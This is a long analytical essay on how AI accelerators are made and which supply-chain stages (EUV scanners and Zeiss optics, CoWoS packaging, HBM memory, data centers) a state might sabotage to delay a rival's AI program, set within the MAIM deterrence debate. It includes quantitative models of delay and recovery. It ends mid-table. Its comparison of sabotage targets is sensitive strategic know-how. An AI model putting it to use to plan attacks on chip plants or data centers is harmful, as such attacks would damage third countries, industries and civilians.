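# Lithography tools, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as targets for slowing a rival's AI program

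## How an AI chip is made, and why its supply chain is discussed as a target

AI accelerators, the best known of which are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, are chips built to train and run AI models. Making one requires leading-edge logic (the most advanced kind of computing chip), very fast memory, and a packaging process that joins the two. A few companies in a few countries dominate each of these steps. Production of the logic and the memory relies on EUV scanners, which print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light and are sold only by the Dutch company ASML. Because there are so few suppliers, some strategists expect that a state alarmed by a rival's AI program might try to slow it by cutting off its chips. Whether that would work, and how much it would harm everyone else, depends a good deal on which part of the supply chain is disrupted.

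### From scanner to data center

Production begins with a wafer, a silicon disc 12 inches across. A scanner projects a pattern onto its light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern or deposit new material, and the fab (a chip factory) repeats the cycle for each layer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners print the finest layers and older machines print the rest. An ordinary EUV scanner costs 170 to 200 million euros, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*, and the newest type about 350 million. Only ASML sells EUV scanners, although Brunel, in *An Epic Failure and a Major Problem for NATO*, reports a working Chinese prototype.

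Nearly all accelerators come from fabs owned by TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer. *Methodology*, which documents the research group Epoch AI's estimates of who uses the world's chip inputs, puts TSMC's share of global capacity in the relevant generations of logic at about 90 percent. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, which are the bare chips before packaging.

The memory comes from other plants and other companies. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made from dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked and wired together vertically so that data can move in and out quickly. Its three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. They need EUV scanners too. heise online describes memory makers exposing more and more layers with EUV, and *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* lists DRAM alongside logic among the future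 uses of ASML's newest machines. A loss at ASML would therefore eventually affect both the logic and the memory of an accelerator.

The next step is advanced packaging. TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer called an interposer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between logic and memory. This step cannot start until the HBM is available, and a failed attempt can ruin the die and the memory along with the package.

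The last steps are assembly, testing and delivery. The *Business* chapter of Nvidia's February 2026 annual report lists Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, and Fabrinet among the contractors for this work. It also describes the supply chain as concentrated mainly in Asia and expanding in the United States and Latin America. Most of the chips go to American buyers. Customers headquartered outside the United States accounted for 31 percent of revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, though a customer's headquarters only roughly indicates where its data centers are.

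### The scarcest input sets the output

None of the three inputs can stand in for another. Suppose that a quarter's supply consists of $L$ logic dies, $M$ gigabytes of HBM and $P$ places on packaging lines, and that one accelerator needs $l$, $m$ and $p$ of each. The number of accelerators is then

$$N = \min\left(\frac{L}{l},\ \frac{M}{m},\ \frac{P}{p}\right)$$

Suppose there is enough logic for 1.5 million accelerators a quarter, enough packaging for 1.2 million and enough memory for 1 million. Memory then limits output to 1 million. An attacker who eliminated a sixth of the memory supply would cut output to about 830,000, while eliminating a sixth of the packaging capacity would not reduce output, because what remained would still be enough for 1 million.

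Short interruptions to packaging and memory production differ in the same way. If packaging stops for a month, memory for some 330,000 accelerators piles up. Once the lines restart, they can use it to package 200,000 accelerators a quarter on top of normal production, so deliveries catch up in five months. If memory production stops for a month, the memory makers can't make up the 330,000 lost accelerators later unless they had a stockpile or add capacity.

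So it matters which input is scarcest, and that has changed. According to Epoch AI, packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded CoWoS, and memory became the limit during 2025. Customers were reportedly so short of HBM that they offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including EUV scanners. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of the Taiwanese memory firm Team Group thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028.

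Other parts of the supply chain also have little slack. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026 both TSMC's most advanced fabs and its CoWoS lines were still too full to satisfy Nvidia and other designers. By October Nvidia had committed billions of dollars to six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes this as reserving capacity at nearly every stage. Spending on that scale suggests that Nvidia expects any one of the stages could hold up the rest. The scarcest input is therefore probably only slightly scarcer than the next, and a serious loss at any stage would soon reduce deliveries.

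The formula is too rigid in two respects. First, the supply to AI is not fixed, because designers can outbid other customers for the same fabs. Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025 for this reason. Second, the amount of each input per chip can vary. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM and its older H200 carries 141, so the same amount of memory could in principle supply about twice as many H200s as B300s. Each H200 would be a worse chip, but a rival short of memory might well accept that.

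Scanners fit the formula badly because a fab does not use them up as it does wafers. The installed base (the machines already in use) keeps printing after new deliveries stop, so a halt at ASML would at first limit how fast capacity can grow without reducing current output.

### Why strategists look upstream

The best-known case for expecting attacks on AI programs is "Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, because a rival that alone had it could dominate everyone else. States would threaten to sabotage such a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff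 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think it is coming anyway, and they want governments to make it more stable through recognized steps of escalation, talks about which projects would provoke a response, and verification.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the claim about supply chains most explicitly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the paper's critics. They argue that sabotage is feasible partly because data centers are large, AI labs have weak security, and hardware supply chains are so fragile that powerful states could block them "for months or years if they ...". They do not say which part of the chain they have in mind or how they arrived at that range. The difference between months and years matters to their argument because the project they most want to deter is a "recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people, and they cite projections that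 a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. It would run on chips that are already in data centers, so a cutoff that lasted a few months, and took a few more to have an effect, could come too late to stop it.

Compute stock is the AI chips already running, and compute flow is the new ones that arrive each year. Upstream losses reduce the flow, not the stock, which may be why most writing on MAIM focuses on data centers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the actions China might take against an American project by severity. The hardware on his list is data centers and their power and network connections, not chip plants. He counts an attack as meaningful if it delays AI development by at least six months, which is a useful yardstick for upstream losses too. He puts the chance that events will follow the MAIM pattern at all at about 25 percent,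 the product of three guesses: that China would expect to lose nearly all its power (70 percent), that it would then act (60 percent), and that the United States would back down (60 percent). *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on military competition in AI, takes a broader view and includes supply-chain vulnerabilities among the threats that states would have to counter.

A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, gets the model without paying to train it. But the rival still needs accelerators to run the model for many users or as many simultaneous agents, and more of them to train its successor. Delaney, considering whether China could keep up by stealing American models, argues that its shortage of compute might leave it uncompetitive even with identical ones. A government that detects a theft may have lost its lead in software, and may then ask how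 to preserve its lead in hardware.

No government is known to have adopted sabotage of chip supply as its response to the theft of model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) urges the United States to commit to specific responses, for example economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences. It says that, as of July 2026, the US government had not made clear how it would respond to such a theft. A thief therefore cannot rule out a harsh response, even though none has been threatened.

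The supply chain that runs through TSMC and the Korean memory makers mostly supplies American AI. Nvidia described itself as effectively shut out of China's data center market at the end of January 2026, and American export controls had already closed off most HBM sales to China. If the United States wanted to slow China's program, wrecking that chain would therefore hurt the United States far more than China. The relevant targets would be China's own, less advanced plants and whatever foreign supply still reaches it. Attacking the chain makes more sense for China or Russia trying to slow an American program. Even then, most of the plants are in third countries that are neither the attacker nor the rival, a problem that does not arise with a data center on the rival's own soil.

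### Four measures of a loss

Start lag is the time between an upstream loss and the first fall in deliveries of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's production timings, a finished logic wafer spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting, and the chip then needs about eight more for packaging, final assembly and tests. These timings suggest that deliveries would start to fall about ten weeks after a logic fab stopped, or about eight weeks after a halt at the start of packaging. A separate Epoch AI estimate places logic production 16 weeks before shipment, probably because it counts from an earlier stage in the fab. Inventories would lengthen all these lags. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of stock at cost in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods, though not all of it was accelerators.

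Recovery time is the time from the loss of a plant or supplier until output returns to its earlier level, whether at the original site or elsewhere. A competitor's spare line can end a shortage long before anyone rebuilds the original. Because the industry is growing so fast, a return to the earlier level still leaves output below what it would otherwise have been. Industry analysts put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If that capacity had been lost at the end of 2024 and restored to its old level a year later, it would have been about half of what it would otherwise have reached.

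The AI-specific share is the part of a bottleneck's output that goes into AI accelerators. According to Epoch AI's figures for the four largest designers, it was over 90 percent for CoWoS and HBM in 2025 but only about 12 percent for advanced logic. A low share makes a bottleneck a worse target because most of the harm falls on makers of phones, computers and other goods, and because AI companies can avoid much of the delay by buying production slots that would have gone to those customers.

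Location means the country that hosts the plant. It determines who suffers the direct damage and which alliances are involved, and it may determine whether the attacker's own economy relies on the plant it destroyed.

People who agree on all four definitions can still reach different conclusions, because no bottleneck ranks first on all of them. The argument for lithography is that recovery would be slow, since only one company makes EUV scanners and it makes them slowly. The argument for packaging is that nearly all of its advanced capacity serves AI, so a loss there would spare most other industries. The argument for memory is that it is already the scarcest input and any loss would directly reduce output. A fourth view is that only destroying data centers would affect the compute a rival already has. Others would use embargoes or a treaty to restrict the same supplies without force. Skeptics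 of the whole approach expect the harm to third countries and the attacker's own economy to outweigh the benefit of the delay.

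## Stopping chip production compared with destroying data centers

A state that wants to slow a rival's AI program can target the chips the rival already runs or stop it from getting new ones. People who favor stopping production point out that most of the compute a fast-growing program will use in two years does not exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), which describes how governments could halt AI development by agreement, suggests that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not have been built yet. On that view, a worldwide moratorium on making AI chips might delay such AI by decades even if nobody controlled the chips already in use.

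The opposing view is that stopping chip production takes effect too late. Installed chips keep running, and new ones keep arriving for another two months or more. If those chips are enough to finish the project that alarmed the attacker, stopping later production won't prevent it. Better software makes it more likely that they are enough, since it lets the same chips do more.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they describe rivals at different distances from their goal. A small calculation shows how much that distance matters.

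### A worked example

The calculation requires a growth rate. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The total stock of computing power has lately grown faster, tripling in 2025 according to Epoch AI, probably because the effects of a surge in sales in 2023 had not yet worn off. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate.

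Suppose, then, that a rival has 100 units of compute and that its stock grows 2.5-fold a year, to 250 units after one year and 625 after two. An attacker destroys 90 units, and new chips keep arriving as planned. After a year the rival has 160 units instead of 250. Without the attack it would have had 160 after about six months, so it is about six months behind. After two years it has 535 units instead of 625 and is only two months behind. If the attacker destroys a fraction $d$ of the stock and the stock would otherwise grow by a factor $g$ each year, the lag after $t$ years is

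$$\text{lag}(t) = -\frac{\ln\left(1 - d\,g^{-t}\right)}{\ln g}$$

The missing 90 units never come back. They just matter less and less beside what arrives later.

Now suppose the attacker leaves the 100 units alone but stops production for two years. At the end, the rival still has 100 units and is two years behind, and it stays two years behind if production restarts at its old level and grows at its old rate. By this measure, even a six-month halt would leave the rival about as far behind a year later as losing nine-tenths of its chips would.

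The halt does less lasting damage if capacity keeps expanding while deliveries are stopped. If production restarted at the level originally planned for that date, the rival would be only about five months behind a year after the restart. Interrupting production without damaging the plants might cause a delay closer to this, while destroying them might cause something closer to the permanent two-year lag.

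The attacker wants to delay a particular project, which needs a certain amount of compute, so the shortfall in the rival's stock is not quite the right measure. The table gives the delay in reaching that amount, under the same assumptions and with production restarting at its old level.

| Compute the project needs | Delay if the rival loses 90 of its 100 units | Delay if production stops for two years | Delay if both happen |
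|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units (what the rival has now) | 8 months | none | 32 months |
| 250 units (one year of growth away) | 4 months | 24 months | 28 months |
| 625 units (two years of growth away) | 2 months | 24 months | 26 months |

Stopping chip production alone does not delay a rival that already has enough compute, and destroying data centers has little effect on one that needs much more than it has. By Delaney's six-month yardstick, destroying 90 percent of the stock is worthwhile only against a project that could nearly run on existing chips. The last column shows that for a project that needs 100 units, a production halt causes no delay by itself but adds two years to the delay from an attack on data centers, because the rival can no longer replace what it lost.

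These results depend on fast growth. At the threefold rate of 2025, destroying 90 units would leave the rival four months behind, instead of six, after a year. Slower growth would make the loss of data centers matter more. There are some signs of a slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of the year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

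Counting only raw computing power may also understate how far a production halt would set a rival back. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A year's new chips may therefore add much more to a rival's capacity to run large numbers of agents than their share of raw computing power suggests.

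A complete halt to chip production is hard to achieve. If plants elsewhere kept making a tenth of the planned output, after two years the rival would be about 18 months behind instead of 24.

### A model of attacks on compute

A quantitative model published in July 2026 accounts for what the example omits, chiefly that software improves as well as hardware. It uses units of effective compute, so if a new algorithm gets the same performance from half as much computation, the same chips provide twice the effective compute.

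The model starts from a threshold, the effective compute needed to train either an AI that outperforms human AI researchers or a superintelligence. It then projects how much compute the United States and China will have, using a published forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on large clusters. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total, in the same range as the roughly 10 percent Epoch AI has traced to China since 2022. The modeler lowers this share to 9 percent by the time of the attack, expecting the United States to partly close off legal imports, smuggling and rented access to chips abroad. For software progress, the model relies on another model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which more compute speeds up improvements in algorithms. Finally, it removes some of the compute and calculates how much later the country reaches the threshold.

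In the mildest of three levels of attack, the attacker destroys either the largest data centers, which hold 50 to 90 percent of the country's compute, or the chip supply chain. In the next, it destroys both. In the most extreme, it destroys 90 percent of the country's existing compute and then 90 percent of the new compute that comes online each month, indefinitely.

Destroying data centers alone delays the timeline very little, even when 90 percent of the compute is lost, for the reason given in the worked example. Attacking only the supply chain produces a peak delay nearly ten times as long. Combining the two hardly raises the peak, but the attack stays effective until later in the race. The extreme version of the combined attack delays AI much longer than either attack alone, because compute has diminishing returns in research and a project's last few chips are therefore its most valuable.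 The extreme version would also mean an open-ended war against a nuclear power.

The factor of ten depends on how long chip production would stay down. The supply-chain scenario supposes that TSMC and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, are both lost. The modeler judges that this would probably remove more than 90 percent of new compute "for years", even if ASML, the memory makers and all the other suppliers were unharmed. That judgment is an input to the model. In the worked example, the delay from a halt is as long as the halt, and something similar must be true here. If Samsung, Intel or rebuilt TSMC lines could restore output within a year, the advantage over destroying data centers would probably be much smaller.

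The scenario doesn't show whether lithography, packaging or memory matters most. Losing TSMC removes logic and packaging production at once, so their effects can't be separated. The scenario also spares ASML, which could then equip replacement fabs. The model therefore supports only the broad claim that production matters more than data centers early on.

The supply-chain advantage also fades. It is largest while AI is immature and levels off at about the time that powerful models start to appear, because by then the rival has installed most of the compute it needs (the case in the top row of the table). A government would be most willing to take such a drastic step once it had clear evidence of a dangerous project, but by then an attack on chip production would have lost much of its value.

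In the model, attacks that begin in the last year before superintelligence delay it by at most three years. The modeler roughly estimates that attacks in general cause a delay of one to five years, and concludes that attacks on compute can delay a determined rival but can't stop it permanently.

### Pooling the chips that survive

A government whose data centers or chip suppliers had just been destroyed could requisition the remaining compute and give it to its leading AI project. In the model, the government gives the project nine-tenths of all surviving compute and of any built later, and the project uses all of it for AI research. This includes compute that would have served customers, which the model otherwise assumes is 37 percent of the leading lab's frontier compute.

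Pooling compute in the leading project nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and suppliers. If the attacker hits only the supply chain, pooling can leave that project with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The modeler suggests that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore backfire by frightening the American government into concentrating its resources.

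Suppose that the leading lab does its research with 15 of the country's 100 units of compute. If chip production stops and the government raises the lab's share to 90 units, the lab's compute grows sixfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary growth at 2.5-fold a year. The lab then has more compute than it would have had without the attack for almost two years, and at the end of a two-year halt it has only slightly less (90 units against about 94). If the attacker instead destroys 90 units and the government gives the lab 90% of the remainder, the lab has 9 units, which initially sets it back about seven months. If its share stayed at 15%, it would have 1.5 units, a setback of two and a half years.

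Pooling helps a victim most when it still has its chips, so it weakens the case for attacking production more than the case for attacking data centers. The size of this effect depends on how much compute the leading lab does not already control. Epoch AI notes that the top labs do not use much of the world's AI compute today. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's stock, and that Anthropic's was probably growing faster still. If the leading lab already had 45 of the 100 units, the same requisition would only double its compute and make up for about nine months of lost production.

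Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This concentration would make it easier for the U.S. government to pool compute, because it would have to deal with only a few companies, all American.

Even so, nine-tenths looks high, because the government would have to cut off nearly every business and public service that runs on AI, in the middle of a crisis. The chips also differ in design and are spread over many sites, which matters little for running thousands of separate research agents but makes a single large training run much harder. Still, pooling half of the surviving compute would more than triple the 15-unit lab's share, so the objection stands.

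China may have less to gain from pooling its compute after an attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, predicts that China will centralize its compute anyway, in clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs, so that at least one Chinese lab can train models nearly as good as the American ones. If China has already done this, an attack on chip production would delay its leading AI project for close to the full length of the halt, because less compute would remain elsewhere to redirect to it. Losing a few large clusters would also hurt the project more.

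### Software progress and continued investment

According to the modeler, the three-year ceiling holds only if there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most of the research and software improves very quickly because better AI speeds up the work of making AI better.

*What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives a median guess that a company going as fast as possible would increase its effective compute about a million-fold in the first year after fully automating its AI research. Hardware growth alone, at 2.5-fold a year, would take 15 years to produce the same increase. Two years of lost chip production would leave a rival with about a sixth of the compute it would otherwise have had, which is a small difference compared with a factor of a million.

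This number is speculative, as the post makes clear, and is extrapolated from how much faster automated researchers would work than people did in earlier years. If it is even roughly right, stopping chip production after research has been automated is nearly pointless. The attacker would have to slow the research itself, which runs on installed chips. Destroying data centers would do that, though by less than the share of chips destroyed. If the speed of research rose with the square root of compute, for instance, losing 90 percent of the chips would still leave the rival's research at about a third of its previous, very high speed.

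If software improves more slowly than this, the rival needs more hardware to reach the same threshold, and chip production matters for longer. Halting production would also slow research, because labs use new chips for experiments. On the same square-root assumption, a lab with 2.5 times as much compute would do research about 1.6 times as fast, and a lab that gets no new chips would miss that speedup. The faster software improves, therefore, the stronger the case for attacking data centers rather than production. Nobody can yet predict the pace with much confidence, and an attacker would have to choose a target before knowing it.

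The other big assumption in the model is that the victim spends whatever it takes to keep its building program on schedule after the attack. The modeler concedes that private investors and insurers would probably withdraw from data centers that a foreign state had shown it was willing to destroy, and suggests that the government might pay instead.

The industry's finances were already stretched before any attack. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to draw on savings or raise money from outside, and lenders would probably reconsider after an attack. If growth then fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the rival that lost 90 of its 100 units would have 60 after a year. That would leave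 it more than two years behind where even the slower growth would have put it without the loss. Attacks on data centers therefore look weak partly because of the assumption that they would not scare off investors.

Lost investor confidence would probably do less additional harm after an attack on chip production than after an attack on data centers. Companies couldn't buy chips that nobody was making, so they might spend some of the money they had set aside for them on rebuilding plants, and the high price of the remaining chips would reward whoever restored output first. This narrows the gap between the two kinds of attack, though a government that regarded AI as vital to its survival would probably provide the money after either one.

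### What this means for deterrence

Much of the debate over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is about international politics in general, but some arguments apply directly to the choice between threatening a rival's data centers and threatening its chip supply.

MAIM's supporters most often propose a recursion, meaning fully automated AI research, as the red line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* quotes Hendrycks as saying that a recursion would probably take months and that other states could detect and disrupt it. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, argues that it could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years.

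If Abecassis is right, chip production is irrelevant once the recursion has begun, and even an attack on data centers might come too late. If a recursion takes six months, the start lag alone means that at least a third of that time passes before a production halt has any effect. A halt would make a real difference only towards the long end of Hendrycks and Khoja's range. A state that threatens production would therefore have to act before the red line that MAIM's supporters prefer.

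Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, greater transparency could help states commit to earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety. A threat to chip supply would need an earlier red line, perhaps one based on how much compute a country was accumulating. But states would have weaker evidence for enforcing it. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, points out that states can't see rivals' progress well and that capabilities may jump without warning. Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry about premature attacks based on bad intelligence.

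Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That may be so, but the dangers are greater when the target is chip production. Destroying data centers by mistake would set a rival back by some months, while destroying chip production by mistake could set back the rival, and everyone else who buys from the same plants, by years.

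Another question is whether the threatened loss is large enough to deter a rival. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state loses about as much by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue and risk the sabotage. Abecassis also doubts that an attack would cause enough loss to deter a determined rival. The numbers above support this view for data centers, because a rival that expects to recover most of the lost ground within a year has little reason to stop. The prospect of losing two years of chip production is more daunting, at least for a rival that still needs the chips, but less so if the rival expects to pool the chips it already has.

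Hendrycks and Khoja don't think deterrence has to be that strong to be useful. A rival that presses on would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also want only to delay destabilizing projects for some years while states work out a verifiable regime. A delay of one to three years might be enough, so the model's results may be less damaging to MAIM than they first appear.

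The modeler replies that time won by force is worth less than time won by agreement. The victim would be certain that the attacker was an enemy. It would probably move its research into protected facilities under military control, where outsiders could check much less of it, and develop the most dangerous capabilities first. Talks on verification would have to begin under those conditions.

MAIM's steps of escalation are also easier to follow when the targets are data centers. A state can disrupt one cluster for a week and stop. Destroying a chipmaker that supplies most of the world is among the most extreme steps in any escalation, and it is hard to do on a small scale as a warning. States can tighten sales restrictions gradually, but those are not sabotage.

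For these reasons, data centers are the better target for MAIM as its supporters describe it, with a late red line and a quick, limited response. Chip production is the better target for a state that acts early, wants years of delay, and faces a rival that still needs far more chips than it has.

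## The case for lithography as the longest delay

The case for lithography rests on recovery time. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, and it depends on a single company, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany, for their optics. If either company lost all its production, recovery would probably take years. But scanners already installed would keep working, so the supply of AI chips would fall behind slowly, and perhaps not very far.

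### One maker of scanners, one maker of optics

ASML has no competitors in EUV, though Canon and Nikon of Japan compete with it in deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older type that prints a chip's coarser layers. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, Zeiss's production capacity limits how many scanners ASML can make. If Zeiss could not produce optics for a prolonged period, ASML would "effectively cease to be able to conduct" its business.

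Companies list their worst cases in annual reports partly for legal reasons, so that sentence isn't a forecast. The money ASML puts into Zeiss is stronger evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*, ASML bought 4.41 billion euros of goods from Zeiss in 2025. At year-end it also had 1.91 billion euros in outstanding loans to Zeiss and had prepaid another 1.19 billion for optics. A company that could buy elsewhere would be unlikely to finance its supplier on that scale.

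A new competitor would face a long development process. Zeiss's *The light behind the digital age* dates the start of its EUV work to a workshop in 1995 and its first series-produced optics to 2012. The light source took longer. ASML's *Our business strategy* reports that the first prototype scanner, released in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, and that chipmakers could not start volume production until 2018, when the source reached 250 watts. But a newcomer today would know that the approach works, and China's attempt to build its own scanners will show how much time that knowledge saves.

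Chipmakers can fall back on DUV machines alone to make somewhat older chips, printing each fine layer in several passes. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says the industry might return to such chips if computing power became valuable enough, but he expects the penalty to be severe. Nvidia's A100, a chip of that older generation, performs about 312 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, while the new Rubin performs about 5,000 trillion. A modern design on the old process would narrow the gap, but a large model would have to be split over more chips, and every transfer between chips takes time and power.

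The fallback would also be weaker if Zeiss were the company that stopped producing, because Zeiss supplies the optics for ASML's DUV machines too.

### How a scanner works, and why its mirrors take months

A lithography scanner works like a slide projector that shrinks the picture instead of enlarging it. The slide is a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and the screen is the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers or more, and EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometers.

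The machine makes EUV light from tin, because neither lamps nor lasers can produce it directly. According to Zeiss, a laser hits a tiny drop of tin in a vacuum and makes it swell. A second, stronger pulse then heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius, creating a plasma that gives off the light. This happens at least 50,000 times a second.

Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses and keep the light's whole path in a vacuum. A large mirror collects the light from the plasma, more mirrors spread it evenly over the mask, and a last set projects a reduced image of the mask's pattern onto the wafer.

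Even the best of these mirrors reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and that takes up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometers thick. Ten reflections at 70 percent would leave less than 3 percent of the light. This is one reason the source has to be so powerful, and why a slightly worse mirror slows the scanner noticeably. The surface also has to be very smooth. Zeiss says that if a mirror were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimeter.

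Bihr (2022), a set of Zeiss slides on mirrors for the newest scanners, lists the steps for reaching that accuracy as grinding, polishing, correction with an ion beam, and coating, with measurements of shape, roughness and reflectivity along the way. Technicians polish a mirror, measure the remaining errors, and polish it again, repeating the cycle several times. With more floor space or staff, Zeiss could work on more mirrors at once but could not finish each one much sooner.

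Zeiss says only that an EUV mirror takes months to make, but a Zeiss representative in World of Photonics' *Hitting a golf ball on the moon* says one of the latest generation takes more than a year. Mirrors for the newest scanners, called high-NA because they collect light from a wider range of angles, are about twice as large as standard ones and ten times as heavy.

### How many scanners ASML makes

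In its July results, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 low-NA scanners, the standard type. It planned to add 30 percent in 2027, for about 85 scanners, and was looking into another 30 percent in 2028, for about 110. These figures exclude high-NA scanners, which are still few, although Intel has begun to use them in volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

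According to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*, ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, told reporters on the day of the company's results that a few quarters earlier, a scanner had taken about 22 weeks from the start of production to shipping. He expected to cut that to 15 or 16 weeks. Delivery takes more than a year from the date of the order. Because 2027 was almost fully booked, a chipmaker that ordered in July 2026 would probably have had to wait until 2028.

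A shorter build time increases output even without new buildings. The number of scanners under construction at any moment is the yearly output multiplied by the build time in years. At 65 scanners a year and 22 weeks each, that is

$$65 \times \frac{22}{52} \approx 27.5$$

If the same space holds 27.5 scanners and each one leaves after 15.5 weeks, yearly output rises to about 92, more than the 85 planned for 2027. ASML could therefore reach its target mostly by working faster, provided that Zeiss and the other suppliers keep up. Dassen mentioned shortening tests and converting research cleanroom space to production as ways to do this.

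Patel's case depends on ASML being unable to expand quickly. In March, Patel put ASML's output at about 70 scanners a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 by the end of the decade, even with aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was considering an output of 110 for 2028. ASML may not reach that number, but its output looks less constrained than Patel suggested.

Demand has grown even faster. ASML could meet only about half of demand during the Covid-era chip boom, according to van Gerven's *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* (2026). ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, promised in April to avoid a repeat "by all possible means". In October, Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that Fouquet expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028. Some customers already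 wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

ASML has no spare output to replace lost scanners, so anyone who needed replacements would have to take them from another customer's order.

### How many scanners a gigawatt of chips needs

The industry measures large purchases of AI chips by the electricity the data center will draw. Patel calculates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires 55,000 wafers of the most advanced logic, 6,000 of slightly older logic, and 170,000 of DRAM. Each of the most advanced logic wafers goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, or 1.1 million passes in all. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

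Patel assumes that a scanner handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time. The number of scanners that would have to work for a year to produce one gigawatt of chips is then

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{75 \times 0.9 \times 8{,}760} \approx 3.4$$

Patel rounds this to 3.5 scanners per gigawatt. A year's production of 65 scanners could therefore support at most about 19 gigawatts of new chips a year, and only if all of them made AI chips. Most leading-edge logic still goes into phones, computers and other products.

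The same figures show how much depends on a fairly small industry. Patel estimates that 3.5 scanners cost about $1.2 billion and that the gigawatt data center that relies on them costs about $50 billion.

They also show how much of the work is for memory. Even if the 6,000 older logic wafers needed 20 passes each, they would account for only 120,000 of the 2 million passes. The DRAM must therefore take up at least 780,000, or nearly 40 percent. This is consistent with heise online's report that memory makers accounted for 40 percent of ASML's order backlog.

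The weakest assumption in the estimate is a speed of 75 wafers an hour. ASML rates its current standard scanner at 220. At that speed, a gigawatt would need only about 1.2 scanners, and 65 scanners could support 56 gigawatts. Real production is probably slower than the rated speed, and many scanners in use are older models, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Patel acknowledges that the estimate leaves out improvements in speed. Nineteen gigawatts is therefore best treated as a cautious estimate of what a year's new scanners can support, even though it assumes that AI gets all of them.

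### Three losses with different recovery times

Losing lithography can mean losing the scanners in a fab, the plant that assembles them, or the plant's suppliers. Recovery times differ a good deal among the three. No company has suffered a complete loss of any of these, so the times in the table are rough estimates based on how long similar work takes in peacetime.

| Loss | First effect on deliveries of AI chips | Time to restore earlier output |
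|---|---|---|
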